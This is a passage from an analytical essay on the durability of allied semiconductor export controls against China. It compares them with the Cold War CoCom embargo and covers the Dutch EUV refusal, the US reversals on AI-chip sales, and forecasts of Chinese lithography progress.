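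Companies rather than governments committed the most famous violation. In the early 1980s, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB bought advanced milling machines for making quieter submarine propellers, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. CoCom banned the sale of milling machines with more than two axes. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold machines with five and nine axes and falsified documents to make them look like two-axis models. The Norwegian state-owned company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls.

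Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests but, according to Lind and Mastanduno, changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. This resembles the backsliding Drezner described among governments. The fraud also went unpunished for years, which fits Stigler's emphasis on detection. Norwegian investigators later found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

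After the scandal broke in 1987, the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban most Toshiba imports, which could have cost the parent company up to $4 billion a year in sales, the Christian Science Monitor reported. The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions and worked with Japan and Norway to strengthen their controls, according to a statement in CIA files. Both countries tightened their controls, and CoCom survived.

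CoCom closed only after the threat that had united its members disappeared. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and the members disbanded the committee in 1994. They replaced it in 1996 with the much looser Wassenaar Arrangement. The coalition had survived its earlier disputes, which suggests that the Soviet threat held it together more than the strength of its rules did.

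### What the embargo achieved

Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics were only one cause of an American lead of about two to five years. A later official estimate, which Lind and Mastanduno also cite, put the lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six years in the mid-1980s, and attributed the decline to Soviet acquisitions. The two estimates for the 1970s are so far apart that either they define the lead differently or at least one is badly wrong.

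According to Soviet documents that a double agent passed to French intelligence, about 70% of the Western items the Soviet Union acquired between 1976 and 1980 were subject to export controls. The proportion was the same between 1981 and 1985, even though the allies had tightened the rules. But Soviet agents met only about a third of their government's requirements each year, and American intelligence estimated that they paid at least twice the market price.

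If unmet requirements carried over from year to year and each had a one-in-three chance of being met in any given year, the average wait would be three years. This is only an illustration, because Soviet buyers may never have obtained some items and would have waited for others even under free trade. But it shows how an embargo can leak badly and still cause useful delays.

A 1985 Pentagon study tried to estimate the value of the controls. Its experts picked out 79 militarily important cases from about 2,000 export applications, most of them rejected. They estimated that approving these sales would have saved the Soviet Union between $0.5 billion and $1 billion a year, and that NATO would have had to spend about as much to keep up. The National Academies panel gave these figures little weight, because the experts had not checked whether Soviet buyers could get the technology elsewhere or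 make use of it. But the panel did conclude from the study that most of the benefit probably came from controlling a narrow range of products.

The allies did not focus their enforcement on that range. In a sample of American licence applications, two-thirds were for goods that any member could already ship to China without CoCom's approval. A US customs officer told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs".

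Soviet economic weakness makes the embargo's effect harder to isolate. According to Lind and Mastanduno, installing new technology could make Soviet factory managers miss their quotas. Engineers often copied Western equipment, but by the time they had reproduced a production line, Western companies had moved on. Even where the technology was available, the Soviet Union had few exports to pay for it. When OTA asked European and Japanese officials and businesspeople whether things would be different without CoCom, the general answer was "yes, but not much".

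Philip Hanson, an economist who studied Soviet technology imports, nevertheless concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. That judgment seems about right. A more precise one would require comparing the Soviet Union with a similar economy that faced no embargo, and there was none.

### Why the conditions may be worse today

Lind and Mastanduno argue that chip controls on China face CoCom's problems under less favourable conditions. The table follows their comparison except in the last row. They consider the concentration of technology among the United States and its allies an advantage in both periods, but the last row also covers how many of those countries could supply the same product.

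| Condition | CoCom | Controls on China | Better for the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to the members | Members belonged to alliances formed against the Soviet Union | Strongly felt in the United States and Japan, less so in Europe; South Korea and Taiwan also fear provoking China | Cold War |
| Trade with the target | At most 10% of members' trade | China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Cold War |
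| Coordination | Regular meetings and common lists | Separate national rules and mostly bilateral talks | Cold War |
| Target's use of foreign technology | Poor | Good | Cold War |
| Suppliers | Often several countries | One to three countries for some essential machines | Today |

Differences in threat and trade change both the losses and the security benefit that each government weighs. In the model from the cartel section, a member with losses of s = 0.5, a security benefit of b = 1 and no extra customers to gain needs a discount factor of at least s/b, or 0.5, to keep withholding. If a country feels less threatened and b falls to 0.7, while fear of Chinese retaliation raises its expected losses to 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.86. China can retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not, for example by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals that manufacturers need.

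China's ability to absorb technology threatens the effectiveness of the controls more than it threatens the coalition behind them. A smuggled machine was of limited use to the Soviet Union if no other factory learned from it, but Chinese companies are much better than Soviet ones were at copying, improving and spreading what they obtain. Lind and Mastanduno point out that China supplies about 80% of the world's exports of solar cells and 80% of its lithium-ion batteries.

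The solar industry is an imperfect precedent for chips, however, because it grew with help from Australian researchers and Californian investors, the kind of help chip controls are meant to cut off. Lind and Mastanduno also read recent Chinese advances in chips and AI as signs that the controls are failing, and suggest that scarcity may have sped up innovation. But they rightly warn against attributing the whole Soviet lag to CoCom. The same caution applies to Chinese progress, because it might have been faster without the controls.

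They also advise against reviving CoCom. They think a formal organisation would force countries such as South Korea to choose openly between the United States and China, and some might refuse to join. This seems to conflict with the sanctions research that found institutions helpful. But CoCom itself had no treaty, and its members still had common lists, weekly meetings and a place to settle disputes. Governments might be able to copy those practices without the formal commitment.

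### The advantage of fewer suppliers

The concentration of chipmaking is the strongest reason to expect the current controls to block more than CoCom did. OTA reported a general feeling among European and Japanese officials that no Western country had a monopoly on any technology, so a buyer refused in one country could buy the equivalent in another. Today only ASML sells EUV machines, so a Chinese company that is refused one has no other supplier.

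CoCom also had to worry about non-members. By the mid-1980s its members had reviewed the policies of some 20 of them, including Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Singapore. Several agreed to stop the resale of goods from CoCom countries, but most would not restrict their own products. Today, no outside country can supply a substitute for ASML's most advanced machines. The machines are also much harder to smuggle than chips, which can fit in a shoebox.

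However, even a sole supplier may want to sell. In the 1970s American companies were the preferred or only source of many advanced computers. Yet computers made up 63% of the value of the exceptions CoCom approved in 1977, and the American government asked for more exceptions than any other member.

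## How the chip coalition has held from 2019 to 2026

The allies have kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 remain in force. The United States, which brought the coalition together, has been its least steady member. In 2025 it stopped sales of one AI chip to China and allowed them again three months later, and in 2026 it began licensing sales of chips several times more powerful.

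### The Dutch refusal of EUV machines

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale. When the licence expired in mid-2019, the Dutch government did not renew it. It needed no new law to block the sale, because EUV machines already required an export licence. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

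The refusal has also applied to foreign-owned factories in China. SK hynix planned to install EUV machines in its memory plant at Wuxi, but Reuters reported in 2021 that American objections had put the plan in doubt, and the plant still has none.

This part of the coalition has survived two changes of American president and several Dutch governments, but it has been the easiest to keep. ASML had no EUV trade with China to give up, and for several of these years it had more EUV orders than it could fill. In terms of the model from the cartel section, the forgone sales (s) were small and no rival could take them.

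### The United States goes first

The American rules of October 2022 restricted both AI chips and the tools for making them. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, written about a year later, describes a policy meant to run for five years or more. Most of the rules took effect within two weeks, so Chinese buyers had little time to stock up. American toolmakers lost Chinese sales at once, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could keep selling. Applied Materials and Lam Research each warned investors that the rules could cost them up to about $2.5 billion in sales over the following year. This gave the American government a strong reason to bring its allies in quickly, and it could point to losses its own companies had already taken.

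The chip rules needed revision almost immediately. At first they covered a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one on processing performance and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia reduced a chip's data-exchange speed and sold the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test and relied on processing performance, including performance relative to a chip's size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about half the permitted performance but was good at running trained models because its memory was very fast.

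In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo treats this sequence as a sign that fixed technical limits cannot keep up with the industry. Triolo advises companies on China policy and wants narrower controls, but supporters of strict controls could also accept this point. The United States made major revisions in October 2023 and December 2024, and the allies had a new decision to make each time.

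### The Netherlands and Japan join

The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published it. In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) attributes the understanding to persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations, a clear security argument, and goodwill from joint work on sanctions against Russia. She calls peacetime controls of this kind, outside any multilateral body, a significant milestone. The decision was difficult in Tokyo, where, according to Park, some officials and business leaders feared provoking China and losing customers there.

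Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023, about six months after the understanding, and the Dutch controls on 1 September. ASML could still deliver some of the newly controlled DUV machines until the end of the year under licences it already held. The Dutch government cut this grace period slightly short by revoking part of one licence, reportedly after an American request.

Chinese companies used the time to buy chipmaking equipment. China imported nearly $5 billion of it in June and July 2023, about 70% more than in the same months of 2022, according to Chinese customs figures. ASML's quarterly results show the change most clearly.

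| Quarter | China's share of ASML's machine sales | What happened to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2023 | 8% | The three governments had just reached their understanding |
| April to June 2023 | 24% | The Dutch government published its rules on 30 June |
| July to September 2023 | 46% | Japanese and then Dutch controls took effect |
| October to December 2023 | 39% | ASML made its last deliveries under the old licences |
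| January to March 2024 | 49% | No new Dutch deadline |
| April to June 2024 | 49% | No new Dutch deadline |
| July to September 2024 | 47% | The Dutch government began licensing two older DUV models |
| October to December 2024 | 27% | The United States issued new controls on tools and memory |

In the last nine months of 2023, ASML sold China about €6 billion worth of machines, compared with about €2.2 billion in all of 2022. That was about €4.4 billion more than Chinese companies would have bought at the 2022 rate, or roughly two extra years of purchases.

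That figure probably overstates the effect of the deadline. ASML said that most of its deliveries to China in 2023 filled orders placed in 2022 or earlier, which it could meet because other customers had postponed theirs. Many of the machines were also older models that the new rules did not cover. China's share stayed near half for three quarters after the grace period ended, which suggests that the deadline was not buyers' only concern. They may also have been preparing for future restrictions or building many new factories. The industry association SEMI put China's spending on chipmaking equipment from all suppliers at $28 billion in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024.

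American export licences also let chipmaking tools reach China. CSIS quotes observers who complained that the United States was granting licences for its own tools "like they're candy". Chinese factories kept the machines they bought during the eleven-month delay at the start, so the delay permanently increased what they could make.

Buyers behaved similarly before other deadlines. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory ahead of expected American restrictions, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from such memory in the first half of the year. The United States imposed the restrictions in December. When governments take months to write rules and announce or leak them first, the targeted country has a chance to stockpile and avoid part of their effect.

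The two allies added further controls after the first agreement. In September 2024 the Dutch government began to require its own export licence for two older DUV models that the United States had been controlling under American law. ASML expected no financial effect, because the change mainly meant applying for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one. In April 2025 the Dutch government extended its controls to some measuring and inspection equipment. The American rules of December 2024 exempted the Netherlands and Japan from the new extraterritorial control on tools, largely because both already had their own controls. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt.

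### Exemptions for allied factories in China

Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC all had large factories in China when the October 2022 rules appeared. According to press reports, Samsung made about 40% of its flash memory at its plant in Xi'an, and SK hynix made a similar share of its working memory at Wuxi. Without new tools and spare parts, these factories would have fallen behind, so a strict rule would have hurt South Korean companies as much as many Chinese ones.

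The United States gave Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC one-year exemptions in October 2022. A year later it replaced Samsung's and SK hynix's exemptions with indefinite permission to bring in approved tools, and in 2024 it gave TSMC the same permission for its Nanjing plant. In August and September 2025 the Commerce Department said it would end all three permissions on 31 December. Around the deadline it replaced them with licences covering 2026.

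The companies got their tools throughout, but their permission went from one year to indefinite and back to one year. The annual licence lets American officials make new demands each year and makes it harder for a South Korean company to plan a factory that needs ten years to pay for itself. The effect on the coalition's durability is mixed. The exemptions probably kept South Korea's government from opposing the rules, but their withdrawal showed that an "indefinite" American promise could last less than two years.

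### American reversals

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in its last week, in January 2025. The rule would have given 18 close allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, nearly free access to American AI chips, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept China and other adversaries cut off. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The 18 allies lost a privilege meant partly to reward cooperation, though several EU members had resented being placed among the countries facing limits.

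The H20 changed status even faster. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the chip to China, and Triolo notes that officials would deny applications by default. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the notice, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. In July the company said the government had promised to grant licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China. But Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chips, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025.

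President Trump went much further in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell China the H200. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export such chips case by case instead of presuming denial. The H200 has more than three times the processing performance allowed by the 2023 limit and nearly seven times that of the H20, by the measure used in the American rules. Applicants had to show that the exports would not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyers screened their own users, and that the chips had passed independent testing in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

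Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to records released in November by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 75,000 Nvidia chips. If each approved chip had about the power of an H100, together they would equal some 4% of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export control bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. He sometimes did so over other agencies' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked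 by a top US official*.

Few of these chips reached China. Kessler told Congress in July that shipments were "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). China let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, only in August. Even then, each company had to keep most of its licensed chips outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

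Nvidia itself then stopped shipping the chips. It told investors on 17 November that it had done so and that its forecasts included no such sales, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The US still permits the sales, so they could restart if Nvidia or Beijing changes its mind again.

For most of 2026, Chinese policy limited H200 sales more than American policy did. The researcher Jacob Feldgoise, quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing preferred to build demand for its own chip industry. That lends some support to the main argument for selling, that American chips take customers away from Chinese chipmakers. But Beijing can change its policy at any time, so the United States can't rely on it to keep the chips out of China.

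### Tightening one rule while loosening another

American policy has both loosened and tightened. In mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, the practice of renting American chips in another country's data centres. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China and some other countries must now identify their users, and exporters face new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Chinese companies had been able to rent such chips legally for years because export controls covered only physical shipments, and the rule closed that gap.

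The rule was issued in an unusual way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Days earlier, the treasury secretary had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang reports that when asked about the delay, Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

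The Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extended American restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List, met a similar obstacle. China answered in October by greatly expanding its controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars, electronics and missiles. In November the two governments suspended both measures as part of a trade truce. The episode shows that retaliation can change the policy of the United States as well as that of its allies. Triolo expects China's hold over these materials to constrain American policy for at least a decade, though that may be too long, since new mines and refineries can open sooner.

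The Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company based there, the day after the American rule appeared. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of basic chips. The Dutch government denied that the American rule had prompted its decision, but it had to deal with the consequences of both the rule and the decision while the United States was settling its own dispute with China.

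### The limits before Congress

Congress is trying to make some of the chip controls harder for a president to relax. In July, three bills were set to go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).

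Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach the bills. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, so H200 sales could continue unless Congress blocked them. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad, and the MATCH Act concerns allied toolmakers.

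None of this was law on 5 December 2026, because both chambers still had to pass the final defence bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so measures attached to it have a good chance of becoming law, but they can be removed before it passes. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. If the ban passes, it would give allies a firmer promise than an agency's licensing policy, though only for 18 months.

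### What allies can infer

A government that has given up sales at American request could reasonably ask why American companies may sell AI chips to China while its own companies may not sell chipmaking tools. Park argues that disputes in Washington over the H20 have already made American commitments less credible. American requests for exceptions created similar suspicion in CoCom. The 15% and 25% payments probably made today's suspicion worse by giving the American government a direct share of the revenue.

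A country could coherently sell chips to a rival while denying it the tools to make them. Chips wear out and soon fall behind newer ones, so selling them could keep the rival dependent, whereas a lithography machine lets its owner make chips for years. An ally that accepted this reasoning would see no contradiction, but it would have more trouble explaining the rapid policy changes on the H20 chip. Within about four months, sales were legal, then blocked, then allowed subject to a tax.

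The model from the cartel section suggests that doubts about American reliability should damage cooperation on DUV machines before they damage the refusal to sell EUV machines. Suppose an ally values next year's benefits at 96% of this year's, but thinks there is a one-in-three chance each year that the United States will abandon the effort. Its effective discount factor is 0.96 × 2/3, or 0.64. With a security benefit of b = 1 and forgone sales of s = 0.5, a sole supplier needs a factor of at least 0.5 to keep withholding, so it stays, while one of two equal suppliers needs at least 0.67, so it leaves.

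The Netherlands and Japan have so far kept their 2023 controls, even through the H20 and H200 reversals. The reversals may still have made them less willing to go further, and the Dutch resistance to the MATCH Act would fit that. But the Dutch minister objected to outside dictation, which would be a reason to resist even if American policy had been steady. Leaving has also become less tempting in one way, because China's share of ASML's revenue is falling. It was 36% in 2024, and Faisal reports that the company expects about 20% in 2026.

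### Commitments in December 2026

| Government | Commitment | Start | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Refuse EUV machines | 2019 | Unbroken |
| Netherlands | License advanced DUV machines | September 2023 | In force; covered more machines from 2024 and inspection tools from 2025 |
| Japan | License 23 types of chipmaking tool | July 2023 | In force |
| United States | Restrict chipmaking tools | October 2022 | In force, with wider coverage since 2023 and 2024 |
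| United States | Restrict AI chips | October 2022 | Tightened in 2023; H20 blocked and then allowed in 2025; H200 open to case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| United States | Give allies preferred access to chips (AI diffusion rule) | January 2025 | Abandoned in May 2025, before companies had to comply |
| United States | Exempt Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC plants in China | October 2022 | Indefinite permissions ended in December 2025; annual licences for 2026 |
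| United States | Restrict remote use of chips by Chinese companies | November 2026 | In force for less than a month |
| South Korea | Comply with American limits on high-bandwidth memory | December 2024 | Rests on American law rather than a Korean control of its own |
| Taiwan | Require licences for exports to Huawei and SMIC | June 2025 | In force |

The commitments on chipmaking tools have lasted better than those on finished chips. One likely reason is that toolmakers can still sell older models in China, so the restrictions don't cut them off from the whole market. Another is that the most valuable AI chips come from American companies, which can lobby the one government able to change the rules.

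### How much seven years can prove

The EUV refusal has lasted seven years, which is only weak evidence of how long it will continue. A commitment with a 5% chance of ending each year would have a 70% chance of lasting seven years, and one with a 10% yearly chance of ending would still have a 48% chance. The record therefore favours the lower risk only slightly, and it does not firmly rule out a yearly risk as high as 35%. The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 have lasted a little over three years, which even a commitment with a 20% yearly risk would do about half the time.

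These calculations also treat each year as a separate test, although the rivalry has been the same and much the same governments have been involved throughout. Seven years cannot show how the coalition would respond to a crisis over Taiwan or a settlement between the United States and China.

From 2019 to 2026, no ally openly withdrew from a major chip control. Late starts, licences, factory exemptions and decisions in Washington weakened the controls instead. Anyone watching only for a Dutch or Japanese exit would have missed nearly all of these losses.

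Nobody has yet seen how the allies would behave if American companies sold large numbers of advanced chips to China for several years. Beijing kept most of the H200s out, and Nvidia stopped shipping them after about three months of substantial sales, so the Dutch and Japanese governments never had to justify their own companies' lost sales while American companies sold chips to China on a large scale.

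## How China's own production shortens the life of the controls

A supplier coalition can fail even if its members keep all their promises, if Chinese companies learn to make adequate chips themselves. These companies have made the most progress in chip design and some kinds of chipmaking tools, and the least in lithography, so the denial lifetime differs between stages of the supply chain.

### Chip design

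Huawei leads the Chinese designers of AI chips. Ma's *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Huawei expects its next training processor in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Eric Xu, the head of Huawei, says its chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia is easy to outsell there because Beijing kept out most of its H200s.

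*China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) estimates that Huawei's 910C chip runs language models at 60 to 70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022 and Huawei shipped the 910C in volume in 2025, so Huawei is at least three years behind. The speed estimate is rough and doesn't cover training.

Huawei can partly make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and it has announced a design for linking a million processors. But that takes more chips, and Huawei admits that it cannot meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The main constraints are fabrication and memory.

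### Fabrication without EUV machines

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it splits its finest patterns across several exposures on immersion DUV machines, which focus the light through a layer of water. Each exposure must line up almost perfectly with the one before, because small errors cause defects.

With this method SMIC can make 7-nanometre (7 nm) chips, a term that refers to a generation of chips rather than a measured size. According to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, SMIC is about eight years behind TSMC, which began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips. SMIC has since improved its process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a Huawei phone chip with more densely packed transistors, though it still uses power much less efficiently than foreign rivals.

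Success with phone chips may not carry over to data centre chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields: few of the AI chips on each wafer will work, because they are much larger than phone chips. If defects fall at random and 70% of phone chips escape them, only 0.7⁶, or about 12%, of chips six times as large would. Designers can raise the share of usable chips by switching off faulty parts, but larger chips remain at a disadvantage.

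### High-bandwidth memory

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, by the end of 2026. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts its yield, the share of chips that work, at 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. At 25%, CXMT has to start 2.8 times as many chips as SK hynix to get the same number of working ones.

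In tests, CXMT's product performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. SK hynix began mass-producing HBM3 in 2022 and HBM3E in 2024, so CXMT is two and a half to four and a half years behind. The leaders have moved on to HBM4.

Prices suggest that denying China foreign memory still works at this stage. Reuters reports that Chinese companies pay several times the normal price for foreign memory bought through unofficial channels. Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50% as memory costs rose.

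### Etching and deposition tools

Chinese toolmakers have made more commercial progress in etching and in deposition, which lays down the thin films that etching machines carve. They now outsell the American company KLA, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). But KLA mainly makes inspection equipment, so Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron would be better comparisons.

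Sales are also weak evidence of quality. A factory uses many kinds of etching and deposition machines, and a Chinese company may match foreign rivals on the easy steps but be years behind on the hardest, so a single figure for the gap would mislead. The AI Futures Project warns that without advanced etching and deposition tools, China may be unable to test its own EUV machines properly at 5 nm and below.

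### Lithography

Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has begun producing immersion DUV machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). By James's count, ASML makes about 130 a year. Aishengna had delivered its first five by July for chipmakers to test at 28 nm, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

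Another Chinese company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), says it buys over 90% of the key components for its chipmaking machines within China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The rest may include the hardest parts to replace. Aishengna's machines still need some critical Japanese parts, according to a Tom's Hardware report quoted by Slashdot. Factories also need photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on a wafer. Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the kinds used in DUV machines.

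China's EUV effort is at an earlier stage. TrendForce (2026) reported that a prototype completed in early 2025 could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts before chipmakers could use them for volume production.

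The AI Futures Project, a research group, has made the most detailed public forecast. It measured how long the leading companies took to reach commercial production and added that time to comparable dates in China.

| Machine | Period measured | Time taken | Starting point in China | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV for 7 nm chips | From the industry's early DUV machines | 27 to 30 years | SMEE's founding in 2002, or its first machine of a similar kind in 2011 | 2032 to 2038 |
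| DUV for 7 nm chips | From ASML's machines of 2007 | 8 to 11 years | 28 nm prototype of 2025 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | From the start of commercial EUV development | 23 years | National plans of 2015, or serious EUV work from 2021 | 2038 to 2044 |
| EUV for 5 nm chips | From ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008 | 12 to 14 years | EUV prototype of 2025 | 2037 to 2039 |

The method relies almost entirely on the experience of one company, ASML, and China's path will differ. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, can take apart imported machines, and have hired former ASML employees. AI systems could also speed up their software and simulations, though the AI Futures Project cannot estimate by how much. But Chinese suppliers have less experience than ASML's, and a delay in one component can hold up a whole machine. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's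 EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* would place China two to four years further back on ASML's timeline, which would push the last forecast to about 2041.

Other forecasters expect faster progress. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also expects advanced Chinese lithography by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*, though he has a commercial interest in arguing that controls are futile. ASML's chief executive, however, said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Some of this disagreement is about definitions. ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so Patel could be right about 2030 even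 if China doesn't start commercial production until the late 2030s.

Few of these forecasts are old enough to check. In December 2019, Saif Khan wrote in CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* that China "very likely will fail" to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. With three years left, he looks likely to be right. Chinese press reports in 2020 predicted that SMEE would produce a 28 nm lithography machine within about two years, which was too optimistic. SMIC began testing a 28 nm machine in September 2025, and a different company made it.

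American officials made the opposite mistake about fabrication. In 2022 they issued rules to keep Chinese chipmakers from making logic chips at 14 nm and below, but in August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip made by SMIC. These few cases suggest that Chinese companies do better than expected when they can get more out of imported machines, and worse than expected when they have to build the machines themselves.

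The next table combines the AI Futures Project's lithography forecast with rough judgments about the other stages.

| Stage | When China could plausibly have an adequate supply |
|---|---|
| AI chip design | Now, though weaker designs need more chips |
| Etching and deposition | Now for many steps, around 2030 or later for the hardest |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2028 to 2030, if yields improve steadily |
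| 7 nm chips in large volume | Early to mid-2030s, or sooner if imports of DUV machines continue |
| 5 nm chips made with Chinese EUV machines | Late 2030s |

These dates are for production at commercial scale. A government that badly wanted a limited number of chips could get them sooner by accepting high costs and low yields.

### Machines already in China

A ban on new machines doesn't stop China from using the ones it already has. The AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. These machines can run for decades with maintenance.

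New machines are also still reaching China. Ball (2025) told a House committee that Dutch rules still let some Chinese firms buy ASML's NXT:1980i to make older kinds of chip, although immersion DUV machines like it can also make 7 nm chips. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes advanced DUV machines that all Chinese companies except certain named ones may buy. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers continued access to older machines a greater risk than the EUV prototype, according to TrendForce (2025).

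A ban on servicing would act faster than a ban on sales, because the machines need spare parts, software and regular adjustment. Suppose China's machines lose 4% of their capacity a year with full servicing and 25% a year without it. After three years with no new imports, 88% of the capacity would remain with servicing and 42% without it. Both rates are illustrative, since nobody has published how quickly unserviced machines fail in Chinese factories.

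Domestic production is likely to undermine a ban on sales several years before it undermines a ban on servicing. Under a sales ban, at a loss rate of 4% a year, China would lose the equivalent of about seven machines in the first year. The 20 machines Aishengna plans to make in 2027 would more than replace them if they were as good. A servicing ban would raise the loss rate to 25%, or about 45 machines in the first year, which is more than twice Aishengna's planned output.

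*Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that American officials tried to close this gap in early 2025 by negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML staff from maintaining machines in Chinese factories. The MATCH Act would increase the pressure.

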